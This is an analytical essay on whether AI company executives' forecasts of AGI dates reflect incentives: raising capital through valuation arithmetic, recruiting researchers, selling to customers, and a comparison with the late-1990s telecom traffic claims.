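Rail and road projects show how incentives can affect forecasts. Rail projects overran their budgets by about twice as much as road projects, and planners overestimated rail passenger numbers by around 100% on average but showed no such bias for road traffic. Rail promoters typically compete for government grants, while road agencies more often receive a block of money to divide among projects. In a study of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated cause of error for 25% of rail projects and no road projects. Incentives may not explain the whole difference, because planners also build roads more often and so have more chances to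 learn.

Frontier labs seem to resemble the rail projects because they get little feedback on AGI dates and their executives ask other people to bear much of the loss if the dates are wrong. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that bias in big, strategically important projects is mainly deliberate, though honest error is also likely. This gives some reason to suspect deliberate bias in AI forecasts, but a general proposition about large projects cannot show that a particular executive is lying.

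Listeners can sometimes correct a forecast without knowing whether the forecaster is sincere. The UK Department for Transport adds a percentage to projected costs, based on how far similar projects overran. To bring the risk of going over budget to 50%, it adds 15% to the cost of a road and 40% to that of a railway. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend this "outside view" as a remedy for both delusion and deception. No one can calculate an equivalent correction for AGI, because there are no completed AGI projects to compare. Forecasts of other technologies are a much looser guide.

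### When the optimist knows more

Insiders may expect AGI early because they have seen more. One participant in the study by Field and colleagues said that people inside the labs remember objections from two and four years earlier that "just turned out to be false". Insiders also see results before release. Of the 25 participants, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will know even less about the best systems than they do now.

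The option-holding executives' failure to beat the stock market shows that confident insiders do not necessarily have better information, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI lab can learn something important from an unreleased model. In the selection example, the founders' estimate was ten years too early only because the calculation assumed that the evidence pointed to 2040. If superior information accounted for half of that gap, a listener with the same information should expect AGI in about 2035. If it accounted for all of the gap, 2030 would be the right estimate and the researchers who stayed out of business would be wrong.

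Correcting for optimism can therefore make a forecast worse. Cotra's January 2026 forecasts of AI software ability were already too cautious, so a listener who lowered them to allow for optimism would have made them less accurate.

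## Raising capital: how a near date supports a valuation

An investor in an AI company pays now for profits that may be years away. To account for the wait, investors apply a discount rate, the yearly return they require for tying up their money and bearing risk. At 20% a year, $120 due next year is worth $100 today, and so is $144 due in two years. The same profits therefore make the company worth more to an investor who expects them sooner.

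### What a date is worth

Suppose an investor thinks a lab has a 20% chance of building AGI and becoming a $5 trillion business, and ignores everything else the lab might earn. The expected payoff is $1 trillion. Discounted at 20% a year, that is worth about $580 billion today if AGI is three years away and about $160 billion if it is ten years away. An executive who convinces the investor to expect AGI in three years instead of ten makes the company worth 3.6 times as much to that investor, without changing its products, its odds of success or the size of the payoff.

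The result depends on both the odds and the discount rate:

| Chance of success | Discount rate | Value if AGI is 3 years away | Value if 10 years away | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | $289 billion | $81 billion | 3.6 |
| 20% | 10% | $751 billion | $386 billion | 1.9 |
| 20% | 20% | $579 billion | $162 billion | 3.6 |
| 20% | 30% | $455 billion | $73 billion | 6.3 |
| 40% | 20% | $1,157 billion | $323 billion | 3.6 |

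Doubling the lab's chance of success doubles the value at either date, but how much the date matters depends on the discount rate. At 20%, bringing AGI forward from ten years to three is worth as much to the investor as raising the chance of success from 20% to 72%. At 10%, it is worth only as much as raising it to 39%. Investors in young companies often require very high returns because most such companies fail. An investor who has already allowed for failure by putting the chance of success at 20% should use a lower rate to avoid counting the same risk twice.

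Delay also dilutes early investors' stakes, because a lab whose revenue doesn't yet cover its expenses has to keep selling new shares. If it sells a 5% stake each year, someone who invests today will have 86% of their original share after three years and 60% after ten. With a 20% discount rate, this dilution raises the ratio between the two values from 3.6 to about 5.1.

Few investors would change their date by seven years because of one speech. An investor might instead start with a 30% chance that AGI is three years away and a 70% chance that it is ten, and value the company at $287 billion. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, hearing "soon" from a promotional executive justified raising the 30% to only 34%, which adds about $16 billion to the valuation. An investor who mistook the executive for a candid one would raise it to 66% and value the company at $436 billion, which is $134 billion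 more than the claim justified.

### What the labs offered investors

Executives therefore have a reason to name a near date when they raise money, but they can also persuade investors with a deadline, a larger prize or better odds. Anthropic used a deadline in 2023. In a document for investors that TechCrunch reported on that April, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. The prediction was about a race between companies and gave no date for AGI, but it still made waiting look risky, since an investor who held back until 2027 might find that the winners no longer needed the money.

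Anthropic did take the lead. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a commentary on the company's prospectus. But its lead has not kept competitors away. Parekh notes that OpenAI quickly followed Anthropic's successful coding products with its own, and that Google, Meta and others came after.

Sam Altman's pitch for OpenAI in spring 2024 was vaguer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, described him as touring universities to raise money and OpenAI's valuation. At Stanford, Altman said that "we're making AGI" and that it would be worth the cost, however high. OpenAI had recently released only a minor update to GPT-4, and Marcus accused Altman of "selling hope" in place of a new product and complained that he did not discuss in which decade AGI would arrive. If Marcus is right, Altman was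 raising investors' estimates of how much AGI would be worth and how likely OpenAI was to build it, without giving them a date.

Marcus thought that progress had stalled and that OpenAI had little protection against competitors. OpenAI's sales have since grown greatly, so those who invested on hope in 2024 got a stake in a real business, though it has not yet built AGI.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a better test of what investors will pay for the prospect of advanced AI alone, because it has had no sales to explain its valuation. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 to go straight to building AI that can do everything people can without threatening them. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of about $5 billion, when it had ten employees, and another $2 billion seven months later at $32 billion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's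 *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). It still had no product, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon when the chipmaker Nvidia invested in July 2026, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

Even SSI's valuation does not show that its investors expected AGI soon. If success would be worth $5 trillion and the discount rate is 20%, a $32 billion valuation requires only a 4% chance of success in ten years, or about 1% in three. The valuation rose sixfold in seven months, which might mean that investors expected AGI sooner, but they might equally have kept a ten-year date and raised the odds from 0.6% to 4%.

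Investors may also have been paying for Sutskever's reputation, to which IT之家 partly attributes the valuation. Nvidia reportedly invested after a rare look at SSI's research, so it had more than his reputation to judge by. It also had another reason to invest, because it supplies the chips SSI will use.

### Revenue as a rival explanation

The larger labs have customers, and their sales could explain much of what investors pay. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year, was $47 billion in May 2026, when the company raised $65 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Parekh, or $67 billion annualised. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue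 at $50 billion by the end of that quarter.

| Company and date | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | None | Not defined |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (listing) | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |

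Reports of Anthropic's value differ because they count shares differently. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a closing price of $97, which implies about 13 billion shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation is based on about 18 billion, probably because it includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later.

Revenue growth alone could account for Anthropic's rise. Garfinkle puts its valuation at $183 billion in December 2025. Its annualised revenue grew from $4 billion in July 2025 to above $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Investors were paying between 20 and 46 times revenue. In 2026 they paid 21 or 22 times, near the bottom of that range, so the valuation could rise eightfold without anyone becoming more optimistic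 about AGI.

OpenAI's valuation also fell after disappointing news about sales. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reported that at the start of October the company was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, with revenue approaching $70 billion a year. A week later, a report that its revenue was much lower than people had believed sent AI shares down. By November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. METR was measuring very fast AI progress during this period, which should have supported the valuation if investors were mainly betting on an early AGI date. However, the wider fall in AI shares may explain part of the drop.

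Revenue growth explains the difference between the two companies less well. OpenAI's sales were 77% higher than a year earlier, while Anthropic's had risen 45% in three months and more than elevenfold in a year. If investors had paid only for growth, Anthropic should have had a much higher multiple than OpenAI, but it had a slightly lower one. Investors may value OpenAI's enormous consumer audience, or doubt that Anthropic's growth will last. Anthropic itself expects its growth to slow, possibly significantly. Some investors may also think OpenAI is more likely to build AGI, but the effect of that belief can't be isolated from the multiples.

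Fear of missing out is another possible explanation. Garfinkle reports "rabid" competition to buy Anthropic shares from existing owners, and demand for the May round so intense that people worried about sellers exploiting it through financial misconduct. Such buyers may be reacting to other buyers and have no opinion about AGI. But the first buyers need a reason to start, and an executive's bold forecast could supply one. Fear of missing out could then lead investors who never heard the forecast to buy too.

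A revenue forecast can also imply a forecast about AI. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that to justify the May valuation, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product) of 40% to 50%. That revenue is five to seven times Anthropic's third-quarter pace. Customers are unlikely to spend that much unless AI can by then do a great deal of work they now pay people for. An investor who accepts PitchBook's target has to believe that AI will become much more capable within four years, even if the investor never uses the term AGI.

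An early date can therefore matter even to a company whose valuation rests mostly on ordinary business. Suppose an investor values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, made up of $921 billion for expected sales of coding tools and other software and $579 billion for a 20% chance of the $5 trillion prize in three years. If the investor decides that the prize is ten years away, the valuation falls by more than $400 billion, or 28%, to $1.08 trillion.

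### Why sell shares that are about to soar?

Sceptics cite the valuations as evidence that the executives do not believe their own predictions. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic was then selling shares at a valuation in the tens of billions of dollars, a tiny fraction of what the world spends on software. Sceptics argue that a chief executive who believed the prediction would have waited a few months, shown investors that it had come true and sold the same shares for several times as much.

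One weakness in this argument is that AI could write most of the code without AI companies earning most of the money. Compilers, which turn code into instructions a computer can run, saved programmers an enormous amount of work, but competition left most of the benefit with users. Amodei could have expected AI to transform programming without expecting Anthropic to collect trillions from it.

An executive who expects the company to be worth trillions may still be right to sell shares. Suppose a lab's founders own all of it and think it has a 20% chance of becoming a $5 trillion business. Without discounting, their stake is worth $1 trillion to them. Investors are less hopeful and offer $50 billion for 10% of the company. The founders could spend the money on computing power, which they think would raise the chance of success to 25%.

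- If they refuse, they keep 100% of a 20% chance at $5 trillion, worth $1 trillion.
- If they accept, they keep 90% of a 25% chance at $5 trillion, worth $1.125 trillion.

The founders are selling a stake they value at $125 billion for $50 billion in cash. They should still do it, because the computing power the cash buys makes their remaining shares worth more. The sale leaves them better off if it raises the chance of success from 20% to more than 22.2%, which is 20% divided by the 90% they keep.

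This answers the objection to selling cheaply, but the founders could also wait. If they were sure that investors would value the existing company at three times as much in six months, they could plan to raise the same $50 billion then by selling only 3.6%. Waiting would be better unless the delay cut the chance of success from 25% to below about 23.3%. An executive who sells now must think that six months matter in the race, or be unsure that the higher price will come. Running out of money would be far worse than selling a little too early, so even a confident executive might not risk waiting.

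A company short of cash can easily answer the objection, as Anthropic could in its early years. By the time of its listing, it was no longer short of cash. Parekh reports that it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and that its operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. It could easily have waited six months. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, so it would still need money on a scale that only a few sources can provide. Its plans may also have made speed valuable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports the company's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

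The terms of the listing give little sign that insiders were in a hurry to sell. Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares, of which existing shareholders were selling fewer than 24 million. They stood to receive about $2 billion, and the company about $79 billion before fees. This is weak evidence, because restrictions on when insiders may sell may have stopped some who wanted to. The company also sold its shares for about $13 billion less than they would have raised at the first day's closing price, though new listings commonly rise on their first day and nobody could be certain of the price beforehand.

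Investors had disagreed about what Anthropic was worth. Deutscher reports that several existing investors thought $1.5 trillion was unrealistic, and that one suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion. An executive who expected more than the market did could have considered $83 low and still been glad to get it.

Investors who bought into Anthropic in 2025 got a bargain. Its valuation has grown at least fifteenfold since Amodei's prediction about code, and most of that growth is not money from later investors. Investors in 2025 had underestimated the company's prospects, although sceptics took the low price as a sign that Amodei was exaggerating them. The company's growth does not prove he was sincere, because someone who privately expected AI to disappoint would also have been happy to sell.

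### When the promise falls due

An executive who raises money on a promise has to face the same investors later. *Entrepreneurial Storytelling, Future Expectations, and the Paradox of Legitimacy* (Garud, Schildt and Lant, 2014) explains how promises that help a new company can later harm it. A founder with no track record tells a story about the future, which makes the venture look credible and attracts support. The story also sets expectations and hides how uncertain the future is. The company will probably depart from the story, and its supporters may then feel misled. Founders can revise the story to win back their trust, but their earlier claims limit how much they can change it.

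The same valuation arithmetic shows how much a delay could cost investors. Investors who pay $579 billion because they believe AGI is three years away expect their holding to be worth $694 billion a year later, when AGI should be two years away. If it is still three years away, the holding is still worth $579 billion and they have earned nothing that year. If the company instead admits that AGI is ten years away, the value falls to $162 billion, 77% less than they expected.

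Correcting the date honestly in one step therefore lowers the valuation far more at once than postponing it by a year. An executive who has raised money on a near date so has a reason to keep postponing it in small steps. An honest forecaster whose project keeps meeting new obstacles would produce the same pattern, so readers cannot infer the motive from repeated postponements.

The need to raise more money should restrain the worst exaggeration. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, went back to investors in the autumn and plans to list its shares in 2027. Deutscher cites a July report that it had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. A company that raises money this often needs to keep investors' trust, although an executive who expects AGI to arrive before investors lose that trust may worry about this less.

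So far, investors have had more chances to be disappointed by sales than by AGI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was unchanged in the two months to the end of November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. If the report is accurate, sincere optimism is a more likely explanation for the missed projections than salesmanship, because a company has less reason to mislead itself than to mislead its investors. However, managers sometimes set targets that they expect staff to miss.

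SSI has not yet faced even this test, because it sells nothing and so has no sales target to miss. It has raised $7 billion and could be about to unveil a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Once it has customers, investors will be able to compare its revenue with its valuation. Poor sales could then lower that valuation even if its research towards superintelligence is going well.

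## Recruiting researchers and persuading customers

A lab can raise billions of dollars and still fall behind if it cannot hire the right people. Few researchers have experience training frontier models, and those who do can choose between several rich employers. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), they consider pay, access to computing power, which company is likely to lead the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. Predicting that AGI is near can make a leading lab more attractive on several of these counts.

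### Why believers want to join

Some researchers want to be present when AGI is built. If AGI is 20 years away, a student choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job at a lab can finish the doctorate and still spend 15 years working towards AGI, but if it is three years away, the doctorate will end two years too late. Axios reports that many people in the industry see only a short window before AI models start to improve themselves, and that competition for talent could intensify as researchers decide where to spend that time.

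Executives also tell their own staff that AGI is near. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In his memo on the change, quoted by The State of AI, he wrote of AGI that "like many of you, I feel it is close at hand". He gave no date and evidently thought many of his staff already agreed. DeepMind was losing prominent researchers at the time, so he may have meant the memo to keep others from leaving, but he could also have written this simply because he believed it.

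When a researcher expects AGI to arrive also affects how much they think a lab's shares are worth. Suppose a large listed company offers $2 million a year in cash, while a lab offers $500,000 a year plus shares now worth $2 million that vest over four years. The cash offer comes to $8 million over four years, and the lab's offer matches it only if the shares triple. A researcher who expects AGI within four years may think that likely, while one who expects it in 20 years probably won't. The lab can therefore hire people who expect AGI soon more cheaply than those who don't. Researchers who joined Anthropic for its shares have done well so far because its valuation has risen.

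Other researchers join because they are worried. Someone who expects AGI by 2029 no matter what they do may prefer to work where they can make it safer. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). This appeal would be weaker if AGI were decades away, because a worried researcher could then do useful safety work at a university first.

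Each recruit can attract others. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of them for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in summer 2026.

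A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if its staff are no more loyal than those at other companies, and Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year. DeepMind is also still gaining more people than it loses. Hassabis told Semafor in June that "we win our fair share of the top talent" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*).

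Some founders, such as those of Safe Superintelligence, could offer recruits little except a research goal and a share of the company. David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which has raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Nolan. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with several colleagues. He said the company might make decisions that did not serve its purest financial interests, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

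A lab can also lose its sense of mission as it grows. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Selling products helps pay for the race to AGI, but it can put off people who came for the research.

### What Meta paid

In 2025, Meta tried to catch up by offering researchers both a mission and a great deal of money. *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers* (Shibu, 2025) describes how chief executive Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited a 50-person team to build superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people in every respect. The largest packages were reportedly worth up to $300 million over four years, according to Fortune (2025), which links the campaign to the lukewarm reception of Meta's Llama 4 model. Ruoming Pang, who had led the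 development of Apple's AI models, reportedly received $200 million over several years. For comparison, the median pay of chief executives at S&P companies in 2024 was $17.1 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The best-known figure, a $100 million signing bonus, is less reliable. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* traces it to Sam Altman, who said on a podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff bonuses of that size. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that $100 million was the total pay offered to some new hires, and that only a small number of leadership roles at Meta commanded a premium. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers reported to have received such a bonus, called the story "fake news", according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Both executives had reasons to shape the story, since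 Altman was trying to keep his staff and Bosworth had existing employees who might ask for more pay.

Paying even $300 million for a researcher could make sense if building AGI is valuable enough. Suppose, as in the earlier valuation example, that the company that builds AGI will be worth $5 trillion. A researcher who raises Meta's chance of being that company by 0.01 percentage points adds $500 million to Meta's expected value, before any discount for delay. Meta's spending is therefore better evidence than an interview that its leaders took the potential value of AGI seriously. It does not show when they expected to build AGI, and a researcher who improved Meta's existing products might also be worth a lot.

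### Do researchers accept less pay for the mission?

Economists have studied whether scientists will give up pay for work they value. Salaries alone can't settle this, because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) avoided this problem by comparing offers made to the same person. An earlier working paper version of the study covers 66 biologists with 166 job offers between them. Employers that let scientists publish their findings offered 25% less on average. A biologist who could earn $80,000 in a job without publication would thus give up about $20,000 a year to publish. But more than nine in ten of the jobs allowed publication, so the estimate depends on comparisons with the few that did not.

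Very high pay at AI companies does not contradict this result. A researcher who turns down $100 million from Meta to accept $75 million from a lab with a more appealing mission gives up 25%, just as Stern's biologists did, and still becomes extremely rich. Measuring the discount requires knowing both offers, and news reports usually give only one. The percentage may also not hold for such large sums, since someone who would give up $20,000 a year for more meaningful work might not give up $25 million. But Stern assumes that the most able scientists value scientific freedom most, which would make a larger sacrifice more plausible.

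DeepMind offers a rough comparison. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers and made it harder for researchers to publish. If AI researchers resemble Stern's biologists, DeepMind should have had to pay more or lose people. Zeki's researchers told Nolan that the stricter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But current and former staff also mentioned low morale, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, which also withholds research that might help competitors, so freedom to publish probably did not attract most of them there.

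Individual motives are even harder to establish. A writer for Fortune (2026) argued that Jumper did not seem to be driven mainly by money and must have thought Anthropic offered better science. That may be right, but Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares. When a job offers both a mission and wealth, a researcher's decision to take it does not show which mattered more.

### When staff believe the warnings

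Researchers who join an AI company because they believe AGI is near and dangerous may later leave for the same reason. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that two researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, left Google DeepMind the same month after raising safety concerns. Engels said that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years.

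Sceptics often see such warnings as a way of making AI products seem all-powerful. Coxon said that his was not a "marketing stunt", and he gave up money to make it. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, in about November, the month the company went public. He still has some financial interest in people believing that AI will be powerful, because he owns shares in OpenAI. But if he had wanted only to profit from that belief, he could have kept quiet for two more months and received the Anthropic shares as well.

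Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence of his sincerity, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because people who resign over the danger are likely to be among a lab's strongest believers. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that competition would push it to cut corners later.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). A lab that wanted to attract worried researchers would do better to tell them that AGI is near and that it knows how to make it safe. Hubinger's reply undermined the second claim, so recruitment is a poor explanation for what he said.

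Resignations of this kind have not stopped the labs from growing. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025, so it would have grown even if every departure had been a protest. The publicity may hurt the labs more than the loss of staff, because politicians and customers also read the posts. An executive who recruits believers by talking about imminent and dangerous AGI therefore risks some of them leaving and repeating the warning with more credibility than the executive had.

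### Selling before AGI arrives

A company selling AI can use a short timeline to argue that businesses should buy now. At a June 2025 conference run by Snowflake, which sells data software to businesses, Altman was asked how fast chief executives should move on AI. He replied, "I think just do it", according to Cloud Wars. He also predicted that in 2026 AI would be able to work out things that teams of people could not, and said that companies with experience of the models would be well placed to benefit, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman*.

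Altman's advice to hurry in 2025 makes sense only if companies learn something from today's models that they will still need when better ones arrive. Otherwise, a company could buy the better AI in 2026 and catch up at once. Companies plausibly do learn such things, since staff have to find out which tasks to hand over and how to check the results, but this does not follow from the prediction that better AI will arrive in 2026.

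Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a firmer deadline in February 2026. He told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks in office jobs such as law and accounting "within the next 12 to 18 months", or between February and August 2027, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. His division runs Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In the same interview he spoke of "professional-grade AGI", which Microsoft expects will win it a large share of the business market, according to TechSpot. He was therefore forecasting the abilities of a product his company hoped to sell.

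Dario Amodei has also warned potential customers about failing to adapt. At an Anthropic event for the finance industry in May 2026, he said software companies that did not respond to AI could "completely go bust", while those that did could do better than ever, Claw Times reported, citing Reuters. Anthropic used the event to announce AI agents for financial work, and Fortune (2026) reports that a joint venture with private equity firms would give the company a direct route to the businesses those firms own. Anthropic's agents may compete with some software companies' products, so Amodei was partly warning them about his own company.

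Customers have bought more AI, but urgency may have had little to do with it. OpenAI's paying business users rose from 2 million to 3 million in the four months before Altman's Snowflake appearance, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales have grown a great deal since. At the conference, Altman said that the models had become much more reliable and that large companies had needed time to work out how to use them. A business can buy a coding tool because it already saves its programmers time, without having any opinion about AGI.

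### Warnings about jobs

Dario Amodei's warning about job losses is the most disputed example of a possible sales message. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave the interview after spending the day on stage promoting Anthropic's latest products. Employers may see a chance to save money in a forecast that may worry workers. For example, a company with 100 junior staff who cost $80,000 each a year spends $8 million a year on them. If its managers believe that AI can do half of that work, they should be willing to pay up to $4 million a year for it.

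Amodei said that AI companies had a duty to be honest about what was coming, and asked critics who called his warning hype to consider what would happen if it was right. He also suggested a "token tax", which would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, and said that this was obviously not in his economic interest. At Anthropic's recent revenue pace of $67 billion a year, the tax would cost the company about $2 billion a year. The proposal is weak evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic would pay nothing unless a government adopted the tax, and its American competitors would presumably have to pay it too.

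His forecast has changed since then. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Amodei was saying that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he returned to the darker view and said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The change is weak evidence about his motives, because both versions can sell AI, one as a replacement for staff and the other as a tool for them. He gave the milder version in the same month as the finance event, but that timing isn't enough to show that he meant it for customers.

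Anthropic's own research gives less support to the warning. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not yet significantly affected the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June and had risen no more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. However, hiring of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI had weakened. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

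These findings do not refute Amodei, who said that the losses "could" happen and whose five-year period runs until May 2030. If McCrory is right, however, most of the rise would have to happen in less than three years. Their publication also counts against the idea that Anthropic coordinates everything it says about jobs to increase sales, since a company doing that would have little reason to let its chief economist publicly contradict its chief executive.

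### Why customers might wait

Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon can also discourage sales. Buyers often wait when a manufacturer announces that a better product is coming, and AI companies release new models every few months. Altman acknowledged at the Snowflake conference that "there's always a reason to wait for the next model".

Suppose an AI system would save a company $100,000 a month after fees, and that installing it and training staff would cost $500,000. The seller says that a model worth $300,000 a month is six months away. If the company has to sign a two-year contract for the present model, it will gain $2.4 million, or $1.9 million after setup costs. If it waits six months and uses the better model for the remaining 18, it will gain $5.4 million, or $4.9 million after setup costs, so it should wait.

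A contract that lets the company switch models changes the answer. The company can then start now and still move to the better model when it arrives. Starting early earns $100,000 for each month it would otherwise have waited, but it may have to pay for a second installation:

| Time until the better model | Second installation costs $500,000 | Second installation costs $250,000 | No second installation |
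|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Lose $200,000 by starting now | Gain $50,000 | Gain $300,000 |
| 6 months | Gain $100,000 | Gain $350,000 | Gain $600,000 |
| 12 months | Gain $700,000 | Gain $950,000 | Gain $1.2 million |

Customers have less reason to start now if they expect a better model soon. A seller can offset this by making it easy to switch, for example by replacing the model behind a subscription without any work for the customer. The experience Altman mentions also makes switching easier, because staff who have already learned to use one model may need less training for the next.

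An executive who wants to sell today's product therefore has reason to predict a great change soon but insist that customers prepare for it now. Altman's advice at Snowflake fits that pattern, though it would also be good advice if switching is cheap. Customers can check whether it is by asking what it would cost to change models in six months, and they can use the answer without knowing when AGI will arrive.

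## Suppliers' forecasts: telecom networks then, chips and cloud computing now

The labs spend heavily on chips designed by companies such as Nvidia and on computing power rented from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These suppliers also forecast demand for the capacity they sell. For example, a chip maker that predicts the world will need ten times as much computing power by 2030 is giving its customers a reason to order chips.

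A supplier usually gets paid before anyone can check its forecast. Suppose a chip maker persuades a lab to spend $10 billion on chips in 2026 to serve users it expects in 2029. The chip maker is paid on delivery, so if the users never come, the lab and its lenders bear most of the loss and the chip maker loses only future orders. The chip maker also doesn't have to predict AGI, because any reason to expect heavy demand helps it sell chips.

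In the late 1990s, a company that sold internet capacity made a false claim about internet traffic, which helped persuade telecom companies to build far more network than they could use.

### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

UUNET, part of the telecom company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance lines that carry data between networks. Dreazen reports in the Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* that a 1997 white paper from another company, Inktomi, quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, as estimating that traffic was doubling every 100 days. O'Dell expected demand to "far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future".

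Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, put the growth of traffic at only about 100% a year. That is still very fast, but the two rates soon lead to completely different networks:

| Traffic doubles every | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12.6 times | 1,978 times |
| Year | 2 times | 8 times |

After three years, a company that built for the faster rate would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed. The measurement was rough, because most internet providers did not publish their traffic, and the researchers used "doubling" to mean growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year. But even at 150%, traffic would have grown only about 16-fold in three years.

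The claim had once been true. Traffic grew by around 1,000% a year in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in ordinary consumers, but growth fell back to about 100% a year from early 1997. Simple arithmetic could have shown that the faster rate had not lasted. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have risen almost 17 million-fold. Each of 500 million users would then have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second day and night. Most actually had modems that averaged about 5,000 bits per second while connected, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

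The press and the public may have misunderstood UUNET's claims. Odlyzko (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, wrote that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another senior executive, had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not traffic on the whole internet. At a conference in 1998, the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either of them noticing.

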